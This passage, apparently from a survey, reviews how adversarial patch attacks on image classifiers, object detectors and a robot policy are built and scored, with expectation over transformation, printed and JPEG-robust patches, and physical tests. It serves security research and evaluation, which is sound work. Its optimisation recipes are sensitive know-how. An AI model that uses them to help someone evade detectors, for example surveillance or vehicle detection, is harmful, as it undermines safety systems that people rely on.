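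Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) went further with the same scoring. In *RPAttack*, they hid every object in the Pascal VOC 2007 test photographs from both YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN while changing an average of 0.32% of the pixels. On the contest photographs, using no more than ten regions, they averaged 3.149 out of 4 points per image over the two known detectors. They argue that hiding every object is much harder than lowering mAP, because any wrong label or badly placed box lowers mAP. The results for Lee and Kolter's patch support this.

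### Why researchers use this test

An attack that succeeds on an exact file proves that the model can fail on an input within the stated limits, without any assumptions about cameras, printers or typical viewing angles. A low success rate, however, is weak evidence that a model is safe. The LaVAN search failed to reach 90% confidence in 21% of trials, but a longer or better search might still have found a pattern that did.

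With exact files, researchers can also study how the failure happens. Brown and colleagues had suggested that a patch works because it is more salient to the network than the real objects. Karmon and colleagues tested this idea on 2,800 patched images, made with 28 patterns that were each designed to work on many images. They adjusted the pixels of each whole image until the classifier changed its answer, then looked for the 42-by-42 window with the strongest adjustments. If the patch were the most salient part of the image, that window should usually have fallen on it. The window overlapped the patch in only 0.13% to 5.4% of cases, depending on the type of pattern and the method of measurement. A window placed at random would overlap a corner patch about 2.7% of the time.

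Karmon and colleagues conclude that the network may fail to locate the source of its mistake, which goes slightly further than the evidence. The adjustments show which changes would correct the label most efficiently, and strengthening a whale may be easier than weakening the patch that prevents its recognition. The finding is still evidence against the simplest version of the salience explanation.

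Scoring unaltered images also has a practical advantage, because it takes less computation. One contest entry needed about 4,000 detector runs, since each of four detectors had to process 1,000 images. If the organisers had tested each image under 1,000 random transformations, as Athalye and colleagues did for their examples, one entry would have needed about four million runs. An unaltered file also gives every team the same test, without differences in printers, lighting or randomly chosen transformations.

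Testing a patch on one unaltered image is also realistic for some attackers. Labarbarie and colleagues distinguish physical attacks from what they call synthetic ones, in which the attacker edits a digital image directly, for example to get malicious content past a detector used as a filter. This attacker controls every pixel and needs the attack to work only once, so a pattern that fails after a shift of one pixel may be good enough. But the test no longer matches the attack if the service crops or recompresses uploads before filtering them.

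### Where "unaltered" stops

Almost every image changes between the disk and a network's first layer, so the definition of "unaltered" has to specify which changes count. A sensible rule is to treat fixed processing inside the model's own software as part of the model, and any earlier change to the image as a transformation.

The contest images measured 500 by 500 pixels, but according to Zhang and colleagues, YOLOv4 enlarged them to 608 by 608 and Faster R-CNN to 800 by 800. A line one pixel wide became about 1.2 pixels wide in YOLOv4 and 1.6 in Faster R-CNN, and blended with the pixels around it. This still counts as an unaltered-image test, because each detector resized every image in the same way and the attackers could plan for it. Both Zhang and colleagues and Bao included the resizing in their calculations. Zhang's group could only approximate it, so they left a margin for error by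 aiming to push the scores of YOLOv4's boxes below 0.3 instead of the actual cut-off of 0.5. If a website had shrunk the same images before passing them on, the test would have become a transformation test, even if the resizing arithmetic were identical.

A network-domain pattern, which is made directly in the network's input values, can contain pixel values that an ordinary image can't store. If the maximum pixel value is 1, saving the pattern as an image turns a value of 3 into 1, which changes the pattern. The original result is therefore valid only for an attacker who can write numbers directly into the network. It is still evidence about the network, but it should be reported separately from results on image files.

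Rounding is a subtler problem. A search for a pattern produces fractional colour values, but an ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A value of 0.5003 on a scale from 0 to 1 corresponds to 127.58 and is saved as 128. The fair test is to save the image, reload it and score that version. Bao avoided the problem by changing pixel values only in whole multiples of 1/255, so the search itself introduced no fractions on the 0 to 255 scale.

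Rounding pixel values seems to weaken patches only slightly. Naseer and colleagues reduced their LaVAN images to eight levels per colour channel, far coarser than any normal file, and the classifier's accuracy rose only from 11.00% to 13.4%. But they confirm that these patches lose their effect when moved even slightly.

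## Surviving transformations made by computer

To make a patch that survives transformations, researchers include those transformations in the search for its pattern. The standard method is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues introduced for faint changes spread over a whole image.

### How expectation over transformation works

The attacker picks a target class and a distribution T of transformations, then repeats four steps:

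1. Draw a batch of transformations at random from T, for example a rotation by 7 degrees with slight darkening.
2. Apply each of them to the current altered image and run the classifier on the results.
3. Work out, for every pixel of the altered image, how a small change would affect the average log-probability of the target class over the batch.
4. Move each pixel a little in the direction that raises the average, and pull any value outside the valid range back to the nearest limit.

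Suppose the batch holds three rotations, and brightening one pixel changes the target's log-probability at rates of +0.4, +0.2 and −0.3 under them. The average is +0.1, so the step brightens the pixel slightly, even though this lowers the log-probability under the third rotation. Over many steps with new random rotations, details that help at only one angle tend to cancel out.

Athalye and colleagues also penalised visible change. Their full objective is to maximise

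E over t drawn from T of [log P(target | t(x')) − λ · d(t(x'), t(x))]

where d is the colour difference between the altered and original images after the same transformation, and λ sets how much that difference counts. A patch limited only by its area doesn't need the second term.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" reports a test of its method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with Inception v3. The transformations included rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, scaling to between 90% and 140% of the original size, small changes in brightness, noise, and shifts within the frame. On average, the classifier reported the target class in 96.4% of the sampled views of the altered photographs, compared with 0.01% for the originals, so the attack accounts for almost all of the 96.4%.

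Athalye and colleagues describe the method's limits. It gives no guarantee for transformations outside T. A wider T generally requires a larger change to the image, and the method cannot work for some choices of T, such as one that replaces every pixel with a random value.

The search in EOT also maximises the target's average log-probability, which differs slightly from the score, because a count of successes jumps from 0 to 1 and so provides no useful gradient. Suppose one pattern gives the target a probability of 0.99 in one view and 0.01 in another. It succeeds in half the views, and its average log-probability is about −2.3. A second pattern gives the target 0.45 in both views, for an average of about −0.8. The second pattern is better by EOT's measure, but if the true class has a probability of 0.55 in both views, it never succeeds. Successes therefore still need to be counted after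 training, even when the average log-probability has improved.

### One patch for many images and places

Brown and colleagues adapted EOT to patches by averaging over photographs and positions as well. They looked for the pattern p that maximises

E over x drawn from X, t drawn from T, l drawn from L of log P(target | A(p, x, l, t))

Here X is a set of training photographs, T a distribution of rotations and sizes, and L a distribution of positions. The operator A transforms the patch and pastes it into photograph x at position l.

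Their main experiment used five ImageNet classifiers (Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19) and the target class "toaster". They compared four things to paste into a photograph:

- **Single-model patch:** trained and tested on the same classifier.
- **Ensemble patch:** trained on all five classifiers together, with the success rate averaged over the five.
- **Black-box patch:** trained on four classifiers and tested on the fifth.
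- **Control:** an ordinary picture of a toaster.

For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random positions into 400 randomly chosen test photographs and counted how often the classifier reported a toaster. They plotted the success rate against patch size, which is more informative than one average over all sizes because the curves show how large a patch has to be before it works. With 400 photographs, a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

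The patches fooled the classifier far more often than the toaster picture did at the same size, so most of their effect came from the pattern and not from showing the classifier a toaster. They had to be much larger than patches made for one image and one position. Disguised versions kept much of their effect.

Brown and colleagues describe their patches as robust to a wide variety of transformations. For the printable version, however, they advise keeping the sticker within 20 degrees of upright in either direction, a range of about a ninth of a full circle.

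### Average, worst case and coverage

Suppose a tester tries two patches on the same 100 images from three views. The first three columns show how often each patch succeeds, and the others show three ways to turn those rates into one score.

| | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | Equal weights | Weights of 80%, 10%, 10% | Worst view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 100% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 82% | 10% |
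| Patch B | 70% | 60% | 50% | 60% | 67% | 50% |

With equal weights, patch B scores higher, 60 to 40. If the first view gets 80% of the weight, patch A scores higher, 82 to 67. The score therefore depends on the chosen distribution of views as well as on the patch. Equal weights would suit a camera that people pass at all distances, while the second set would suit one at a doorway that films nearly everyone from the same spot.

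The worst-view score needs no weights, but it does need a list of views, and adding one impossible view brings every patch down to zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, connect the average and the worst case in one formula. Their attacker looks for the change that minimises

the largest value, over all weights w, of w₁F₁ + … + w_K F_K − (γ/2) · [(w₁ − 1/K)² + … + (w_K − 1/K)²]

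F₁ to F_K are the attacker's losses under K kinds of transformation, and the weights add up to 1. The first part of the formula shifts weight towards the transformations where the attacker's loss is highest, and the second part penalises unequal weights. When γ is near zero, only the highest loss counts, and when γ is very large, the formula becomes the plain average of the losses.

If the loss is the failure rate in each view and γ is 1, patch B's weights become about 23%, 33% and 43%, and its weighted success rate is 58%, close to its plain average. Patch A's weight moves entirely to its two bad views, and its weighted success rate drops to 10%. A tester can also use the weights to see which transformations make the attack fail most often.

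Which view counts as "worst" also depends on whether one takes the attacker's side or the model's. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), which does not involve patches, reports that a classifier's accuracy is much lower under the most harmful rotation and shift than under random ones. An attacker who can choose how to place a patch similarly cares about the best view, where patch A beats patch B by 100 to 70, while one with no control over the camera cares about the average or the worst view.

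When there are too many views to test, testers can only search for the worst one. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* approximates it with the worst of ten random tries. The score then depends on the number of tries. If a patch fails in 5% of all views, ten random tries will include a failure about 40% of the time, and 100 tries will more than 99% of the time.

Coverage is a compromise between the average and the worst case. An image counts as a success if the patch works on it in at least q% of the views. If q is 30, one view out of three is enough, and patch A succeeds on all 100 images while patch B succeeds on 70 to 100 of them. If q is 60, the patch must work in two views, and patch A succeeds on 10 to 20 images and patch B on 40 to 90. The exact counts within these ranges depend on whether a patch fails on the same images in every view, which the table doesn't show. To report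 coverage, a tester has to keep the result for every image in every view.

### Made with EOT, tested on something else

When researchers say they "used EOT", they are describing how they made a patch, not how they scored it. *AdvScene* makes this point about evaluation in general, and MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) complain in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* that evaluations often conflate the two. Their own patches count as successful only if, in the unaltered image, the score of the detector's original top class drops by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or lower.

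One version of their attack adds an EOT term to the search. Its success rate on unaltered images was 79.3% against YOLOv5, compared with 77.5% for the basic version. Against Faster R-CNN it was 87.6% compared with 89.7%, and against YOLOS, a detector with the newer transformer design, it was 60.2% compared with 59.1%. The EOT term made little difference to these scores, which don't measure whether it made the patches more robust to transformations.

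The label also covers very different distributions. Here are some of the ranges that three studies used to make their attacks:

| | Rotation in the image plane | Size | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | up to 22.5° either way | 90% to 140% | shifted by up to 0.05 |
| *Vision Transformers* | up to 20° either way | 25% to 125% | shifted by up to 0.1 |
| *Fool the Stoplight* | up to 10° either way | no random resizing listed | multiplied by 0.4 to 1.6 |

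*Vision Transformers* (2025) covers a fivefold range of sizes, and *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), which attacks traffic-light detectors, covers a much wider range of brightness. If each team tested its patch only on its own range, their success rates would not be comparable.

Another weakness of testing on the training range is that the result mainly shows the search succeeded. Fresh random draws from T do guard against a patch that fits only the particular angles drawn in training, but they stay within the range the attacker chose. The attacker doesn't control where the camera will be, so a test should also include angles, sizes and positions that the search never covered.

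### Rotation, size and position

In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) limited the computer-made transformations in training and used the full range in testing. For each experiment, they picked 100 target classes at random, made one patch per class to attack the ResNet-50 classifier, and tested each patch on 512 photographs.

The researchers widened the range of training rotations in steps of 36 degrees. Patches trained on a wide range had a higher average success rate over all angles but a lower peak. The researchers suggest that a detail in the pattern that helps at one angle can reduce the patch's effect at another.

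Size mattered most. Success dropped sharply when the patch's side was shorter than 30% of the image's side, which is 9% of the image's area for a square patch. The single-image LaVAN patches covered only 2%. Patches trained at large sizes also worked better at small sizes than patches trained at small sizes did at large ones. Fendley and colleagues think that training at high resolution makes the search rely less on individual pixels and more on patterns that survive shrinking. Their paper also develops semi-transparent patches so that larger patches can be less conspicuous.

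For position, they compared random placement with placement on the most and least salient spots, meaning those that matter most and least to the classifier's score for the true class. The success rates below are for the 15 target classes in the middle of their ranking:

| Placement in training | Tested on the most salient spots | Tested at random positions | Tested on the least salient spots |
|---|---|---|---|
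| Most salient spots | 88.8% | 82.1% | 73.3% |
| Random positions | 89.7% | 84.2% | 76.7% |
| Least salient spots | 72.9% | 65.3% | 88.5% |

Fendley and colleagues conclude that it is best to place a patch by the same rule in training and in use, and that random placement in both is nearly as good as any cleverer rule. The bottom row fits the first conclusion well, but the middle row doesn't, since patches trained at random positions did best on the most salient spots. The average of 84.2% over random positions also doesn't show the 13-point difference between good and bad spots.

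The target class made an even bigger difference. With random placement throughout, success averaged 94.8% for the 15 easiest target classes and 34.9% for the 15 hardest. Sorting classes by their results makes some of that gap inevitable, but a study that reports only "toaster" or another convenient class could get a success rate almost anywhere between those averages.

### Turning the patch in three dimensions

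In *Patch Attack Invariance*, Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021) extended this work to a flat patch in front of a simulated camera. They varied yaw (the patch turns sideways like a door), roll (it turns like a steering wheel) and distance. They again attacked ResNet-50, using 15 target classes: five easy, five medium and five hard, based on early trials. They tested each patch on 320 photographs at every setting.

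Their score is called mean attack success over transformations, or mAST:

mAST = average over target classes c of [1/(β − α)] · ∫ S_c(φ) dφ, for φ from α to β

S_c(φ) is the success rate for target class c at setting φ, such as a yaw of 30 degrees. Dividing the integral over the tested range, from α to β, by the width of that range gives the average success rate. The table compares the narrowest and widest training ranges.

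| Change tested | Training range | Easy classes | Medium classes | Hard classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw | none | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Yaw | up to 60° either way | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Roll | none | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Roll | full circle | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Distance | 7 m only | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Distance | 4 to 10 m | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

The roll results show that a patch can score very differently under the two standards. For the easy classes, patches trained without rotation succeeded nearly 100% of the time when upright, but averaged 8% over a full circle. Training on the full circle raised that average to 81% but lowered the peak. For the medium classes, widening the training range from 90 degrees either way to the full circle brought no improvement (0.50 versus 0.49).

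Training on a wider range of transformations does not always make a patch more robust. In Lennon and colleagues' results for the hard classes, mAST with roll peaked at 0.04 for training on 45 degrees either way, then fell to 0.02 as the range widened. With yaw, it fell from 0.09 at 20 and 40 degrees to 0.07 at 60. Lennon and colleagues nevertheless say that a wider range helped in all their experiments. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reports that adding weather effects in training did not improve patches against aerial detectors and may have weakened them.

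Training could not make the patches work at every yaw angle. Success dropped steeply at about 60 degrees, where the patch looks half as wide as it does from the front, and was almost always zero by 70 degrees, where it looks only about a third as wide. The yaw test covered 90 degrees either way, so a patch that worked perfectly up to 60 degrees and never beyond would score only 0.67. The best result was 0.52, but if all of that success came from within 60 degrees, the same patches would score 0.78 in a test that stopped there.

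Lennon and colleagues measured only average performance and left the worst case to later work. Over their full yaw range, the worst-case score would be zero for nearly every patch. A worst-case score is useful only over a narrower range, such as the angles from which a sign is visible to an approaching car.

They also varied yaw and roll together, and each seemed to have much the same effect as when varied alone. If this holds more widely, testers could learn a good deal by changing one thing at a time, without trying every combination. But the experiment covered only two kinds of rotation on one classifier, and did not test combinations such as small size and heavy compression.

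### ImageNet-Patch as a fixed benchmark

Making new patches for every model is slow, and a poor search for patches can make a weak model look strong. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) offers ten ready-made patches instead, each with its own target class, such as "banana" or "electric guitar". Each patch is 50 by 50 pixels and covers about 5% of a 224 by 224 image.

The researchers trained each patch on 20 photographs and three older classifiers at once (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet). In each round of training, they randomly rotated the patch by up to 22.5 degrees either way and shifted it by up to 68 pixels from the centre in each direction. They then pasted each finished patch into 5,000 test photographs, with rotations and shifts drawn from the same distribution, which gave 50,000 images. Anyone can test a classifier on these images without making a patch.

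The benchmark reports accuracy without a patch, accuracy with one, and the share of images for which the classifier reports the target class. A few results show why it needs all three:

| Classifier | Accuracy without a patch | Accuracy with a patch | Target class reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet (used in training) | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
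| A ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks | 62.5% | 49.5% | 0.5% |

MobileNet lost nearly 20 points of accuracy and the hardened ResNet-50 lost 13, even though the patches rarely made them predict the target class. Some of that loss comes from covering part of the picture, so Pintor and colleagues also tested random patches. Across 127 classifiers, accuracy without a patch was more closely related to accuracy with a random patch than to accuracy with an adversarial one.

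They concede that the benchmark gives only an approximate first check. An attack made for the classifier under test would measure its weakness more accurately, and the benchmark's patches target only ten of 1,000 classes. A good result may mean that a classifier resists patches, or merely that these patches don't transfer to it.

The benchmark has further gaps as a test of robustness to transformations. It uses the same ranges of transformations for training and testing, and it never changes the patch's size, which Fendley and colleagues found to be the most important factor. Each patch appears only once in each photograph, so the results can give an average over rotations and shifts, but not a worst case or a coverage score for individual photographs.

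### Changing the patch or the whole image

All the patch experiments above transform only the patch, which imitates an attacker who sticks the same patch in different places. Pintor and colleagues point out that one attack on face recognition instead transforms the whole image after the patch is added, which is closer to what happens when a camera tilts or a website processes an upload.

A patch could fail when it moves alone but survive when the whole image moves, because the pixels beside it can matter. In the four-pixel strip from earlier, moving only the patch (0.0, 1.0) one place to the left turned 0.9, 0.8, 0.0, 1.0 into 0.9, 0.0, 1.0, 0.6, which gave the patch a new neighbour on each side. Moving the whole strip gives 0.8, 0.0, 1.0 and then a new pixel from outside the frame, so the patch still has the 0.8 beside it. The LaVAN patches worked in another photograph only when the researchers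 moved a border of the original image along with them.

Transforming the whole image makes recognition harder for the model even without an attack. In the experiment by Athalye and colleagues, Inception v3 recognised the transformed original photographs 70.0% of the time and the attacked versions 0.9% of the time. Since the model already failed on 30% of the views without the attack, the attack gain for suppression is about 69 points. The tester needs a new set of results without a patch for every transformation of the whole image, but one set is enough when only the patch changes.

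### Resizing, cropping and compression

Some changes happen entirely in software, such as when a website shrinks an uploaded image, crops it to a square and saves it as a JPEG.

Shrinking an image blends neighbouring pixels. If a patch alternates black (0) and white (1) pixels, halving its width by averaging pairs turns every pixel grey (0.5) and erases the pattern. Stripes two pixels wide would survive. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) used this idea to make patches out of small areas of uniform colour, and let the search adjust the areas' shapes as well as their colours.

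The tests used photographs of people and the YOLOv2 detector, with the detector's own output as ground truth. Average precision was 100% without a patch, 92.23% with a random patch, 24.97% with the earlier patch by Thys and colleagues, and 16.28% with the best of the new patches. Adding the uniform areas only after training gave 30.64%, which is worse for the attacker than leaving them out, so they must be in place while the pattern is being trained.

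These results suggest that coarser patterns help, but they don't isolate the effect of resizing. Bagley and colleagues scored all the patches under one digital procedure and did not report how success changes as the patch shrinks, so the new patches might be stronger for some other reason. Against another detector, YOLOv5s, the earlier patch was the strongest.

Cropping can remove part of a patch as well as shift it. Suppose a 256 by 256 pixel image has a 42 by 42 pixel patch in one corner, and the software keeps only the central 224 by 224 pixels. The crop cuts 16 pixels from each edge and leaves 26 by 26 pixels of the patch, or 38% of its area. If the patch then fails, the cause may be the lost area rather than the shift, so a tester should record how much of the patch remains.

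JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks and stores the fine detail in each block less precisely. A quality setting of up to 100 controls how much detail survives. *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) measured how this compression affects a patch that attacks a robot. The robot's model, π₀, takes camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. The patch covers about 2% of the view from a simulated camera on the robot's wrist, always in the same place. The attack succeeds when the robot fails a task, so the success rates don't measure suppressed recognition, but the patch's pattern must still survive compression.

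Without compression, the patch broke 99.8% of the tasks that the robot could otherwise do, averaged over four groups of tasks. The researchers then compressed the images at five quality settings and measured the robot's performance at each one with and without the patch. At quality 75 and above, the patch still broke 75% to 100% of tasks in two groups and 38% to 94% in a third. At quality settings of about 50 to 60 and below, it broke 0% to 12% in those three groups. In the fourth group, which has longer tasks, it still broke 16% to 21% at the strongest compression. Some of those failures may have occurred because the patch covered part of the image, since a random patch broke about 9% of the longer tasks even without compression.

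Without the patch, the robot still completed 71% to 100% of its tasks at every setting, so the compression weakened the attack without disabling the robot. Tae and Lee then made a new patch with JPEG compression included in the search. At quality 50, the new patch had a success rate of 28.7%, compared with 2% for the original. A low score under compression may show only that the attacker did not prepare for it, so testing how compression affects patches in general requires both kinds.

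## Printed patches and rendered scenes

When testers rotate or compress an image by computer, they choose one change and know exactly how strong it is. Printing and filming a patch alters its colour, sharpness, shape and brightness at once, by amounts testers can only estimate afterwards. This makes a physical test more realistic but a failure harder to explain.

### What the printer and the camera change

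A printer mixes a handful of inks, so it cannot reproduce every colour in an image file. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, printed three patches on a professional machine that costs about $35,000. They photographed the prints with three cameras and compared the photographs with the original files. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed. That percentage exaggerates the difference, because it counts a change of one step out of 255 the same as a change from black to white. The largest change in any one pixel averaged 221 steps, but a slight misalignment between photograph and file could cause a change that large at any sharp edge.

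The camera also adds noise, so a patch on a real object never reaches the model as exactly the same pixels twice. When the same team photographed an unchanging laboratory scene every 30 seconds, an average of 78% of the pixels differed from one picture to the next.

Distance and angle further change how the patch looks to the camera. From far away, it covers fewer pixels and its fine detail blends together, as it does when software shrinks an image. A slanted view squeezes it in one direction. Lighting changes the printed colours again, and if the scene is too bright for the camera's exposure setting, all the pale tones turn the same white.

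### How film of a patch becomes a score

Most testers film a patch and report the share of frames in which the attack succeeds. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, show why that number needs a baseline. They pointed a camera through a sheet of Plexiglas at a green vase and fixed patches two inches wide to the sheet. They varied the vase's distance from the sheet, its alignment with the patch, and the light bulb, which gave 20 conditions. In each one they ran the detector YOLOv2 on 500 frames for each of three trained patches and for a square of plain white paper. Their score is

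S = average over all conditions of (detections without the patch − detections with it) / 500

This is the attack gain, averaged over conditions.

| On the sheet | Detections of the vase per 100 frames | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78 | 0 |
| White paper | 54 | 0.241 |
| Trained patch, objectness only | 64 | 0.135 |
| Trained patch, objectness and class | 35 | 0.424 |
| Trained patch, objectness and class, more training photographs | 24 | 0.536 |

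The white paper hid the vase better than one of the trained patches. A perfect patch could score at most 0.78, because the detector often missed the bare vase. At the closest distance under the LED bulb, the detector missed the bare vase in all 500 frames but found it in all 500 with the white paper in place.

Counting boxes instead of frames also distorted the scores. In one condition, the detector reported 955 vases in 500 frames because it usually drew two boxes on the same vase. Counting each frame once would raise that patch's score from 0.424 to about 0.47.

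Lighting also had a large effect. With the vase centred 15 inches behind the sheet, the detector found it behind the objectness-only patch in one of 500 frames under the halogen bulb and in all 500 under the LED. Without a patch, it found the vase in 298 frames under the halogen bulb and in all 500 under the LED, so the bulb changed both the patch's effect and the detector's performance without one.

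Five hundred frames of a motionless scene are also much weaker evidence than 500 separate trials. In most conditions the count was at or near 0 or 500, so the experiment has about 20 data points per patch rather than 10,000. When Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero compared results across the two alignments, none of the four scores differed significantly from zero.

Other researchers score the detector's confidence instead. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* follows the same car through one film with a printed patch and another without. It then computes two ratios:

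- **Objectness score ratio:** the car's average objectness with the patch, divided by its average without.
- **Normalised detection rate:** the share of frames in which the car's objectness reaches a chosen cut-off with the patch, divided by the share without.

Suppose a car without a patch scores 0.9 in every frame. One patch lowers the score to 0.45 in every frame, while a second leaves it at 0.9 in half the frames and lowers it to zero in the rest. Both have an objectness score ratio of 0.5. At a cut-off of 0.5, the first patch hides the car in every frame and the second hides it in half of them. At a cut-off of 0.4, the first patch never hides the car, while the second still hides it in half the frames.

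Dividing the two shares also gives different results from subtracting them. If one patch lowers the share of frames with a detection from 100% to 50% and another lowers it from 20% to 10%, both have a normalised detection rate of 0.5, but their attack gains are 50 and 10 points. Readers need the two original shares to tell these cases apart.

### How much of the effect survives printing

Biton and colleagues measured the loss directly. They made patches for a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant. They attacked YOLOv3 with DPatch, and Faster R-CNN with a software library's version of Lee and Kolter's attack. They tested each patch as a digital overlay and as a sticker, with the camera half a metre away. The table gives the detectors' mean confidence in the true object.

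| Detector | No patch | Digital patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Average | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The printed patches lowered confidence by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.31 for the digital ones. For the potted plant, both detectors were slightly more confident with the sticker than without any patch.

Most of the digital patches were already weak, however. At a cut-off of 0.5, they would have hidden the object in two of the ten object-detector combinations, and the stickers in none. The team used the library's default settings and lists no random transformations in training. The gap therefore applies to patches not prepared for a camera, and a patch trained with EOT might lose less of its effect.

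Biton and colleagues conclude that attackers must train patches in the physical world to be sure of success. Their method projects a pattern onto the object, photographs it, adjusts the pattern and repeats, so the training accounts for errors introduced by the projector and camera. It is less clear that physical training is necessary, because some patches trained entirely by computer remain effective when printed.

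The aerial car study trained patches on photographs of a side street, taken from the tenth floor of a building, and of a car park, taken from a drone at 60 metres. One design lay on the car's roof, and the other consisted of three strips on the ground around the car. The table shows how far each design lowered the objectness score in the side street. The results for the printed patches are for parked cars in sunlight.

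| Test | Patch on the roof | Strips around the car |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | 71% | 81% |
| Printed, grey car | 75% | 57% |
| Printed, white car | 72% | 25% |

The digital and printed percentages use slightly different averages, but the roof patch lost no effectiveness in print, while the strips went from being the stronger design to the weaker one. In the car park, the roof patches lowered objectness by 88% in the digital test and by 79%, 49% and 25% on three real cars.

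*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* includes no printed control, so its weaker results are hard to interpret. In its digital car-park test, a random pattern on the roof lowered objectness by 51%. A printed patch that lowers objectness by only 25% may have no effect beyond covering part of the car.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, from June 2026, cites the earlier study in its table of printed results and repeats that study's values. The frame totals match too, so this does not appear to be a second physical test. The digital experiments are new, and the strips again did better, lowering objectness by 86% compared with 73% for the roof patch. The paper suggests that the strips depend on an exact arrangement of car and background, which small placement errors disturb, whereas a roof patch moves with the car.

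The new digital results also show that the choice of score can reverse a conclusion. The paper's conclusion that simulated weather in training does not help is based on objectness, which the patches trained without it lowered more in all six comparisons. But the paper also reports mAP, which the weather-trained patches lowered more in all six. For example, the roof patch trained with weather lowered objectness by only 54% but reduced mAP to 4.1%, compared with 6.0% for the one trained without it.

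In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues fixed patches four feet square to the roof of a Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. A drone filmed the Jeep crossing a desert property in California, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). The team ran four versions of Faster R-CNN on the footage and found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

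The same kind of patch had done well in digital tests, at least by mAP. On one set of drone photographs, a large patch cut mAP from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random pattern left it at 0.71. But average recall dropped only from 0.77 to 0.73, so the detector still found nearly every vehicle and the patch mainly added false boxes. The patch did suppress detection on another set, of photographs taken from aircraft, where it cut recall from 0.62 to 0.01 and a random pattern lowered it only to 0.38.

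Hartnett and colleagues then looked for the cause of the failure. Close-up phone pictures of the printed patches produced false detections, so printing alone had not destroyed the pattern. A patch added digitally to a desert frame also worked, so the desert was not the cause. They suspect the change of scale. In one set of satellite training images, each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide represents a square 48 metres across. The printed version was 1.2 metres across, about 40 times smaller. In a purely digital trial, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size ended its effect.

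Their conclusion that patches pose no serious threat to overhead detectors, at least with current methods, is too broad for this evidence. They trained only one patch with random transformations, and that one covered only sizes from half to double. The detectors were also poorly suited to the desert, and one labelled the Jeep a haul truck even without the patch.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* tested roof patches about as wide as those on the Jeep, and most of them clearly lowered the detector's scores. They were trained on pictures of the same street or car park where they were tested, at roughly the size they would appear there. The cameras were also much closer, so the comparison cannot prove that the better training made the difference, but it makes it unlikely that overhead detectors are generally immune to patches.

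### Geometry carries over better than colour

*Breaking the Illusion* separates these influences by changing one at a time in a single indoor scene. The researchers photographed a printed patch among a few household objects, then tried to reproduce each change by computer. They made their main patch with Lee and Kolter's method, intending it to suppress every detection in the scene.

Geometric changes had similar effects on the printed and digital patches. The patch kept working when the researchers tilted it sideways or backwards by up to about 40 degrees, but stopped working when they turned it like a steering wheel by more than 20 degrees. Larger patches suppressed more detections. Digital tests predicted which changes would hurt the printed patch, but they overstated its strength because the digital patch was stronger throughout.

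With the camera's exposure fixed, the printed patch lost its effect once the room was bright enough to turn parts of the picture pure white. The digital patch worked about equally well at every brightness. A camera that adjusts its own exposure would avoid some of this overexposure, but its pictures would be noisier in dim scenes.

The team also lit the scene with a coloured lamp. The printed patch failed over a wide range of blue and violet light, while shifting the hue digitally disturbed it only slightly, and at different hues. They then trained a small neural network to find the changes in hue, brightness, contrast and saturation that best imitated the lamp. In their example, the detector's mAP was 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the imitation, so the digital test made the patch look much stronger than it was.

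Part of that difference may arise because the network imitated the lamp poorly. The researchers had only 28 photographs for the network and kept one for the final test. They argue that no overall colour adjustment could fully reproduce the lamp's effect, because each material reflects light differently. Whatever the cause, a patch that still works after random colour changes by computer may fail under a real coloured light.

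### Cardboard people and a screen

Physical tests are hard to compare because people move, daylight changes, and patch placement varies. Bagley and colleagues argue that a success rate counted from video frames does not allow a fair comparison under these conditions. In November 2025 they proposed a more controlled protocol. A life-sized cardboard cut-out of a celebrity stands in a laboratory with constant lighting, and a flat screen in front of it displays one patch after another. The cut-out does not move, and every patch appears in the same place and at the same size.

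The team filmed six cut-outs from 2 to 9 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees above or below. For each patch, they averaged the detector's highest score from every frame. They repeated the test with a black screen and with random noise as baselines.

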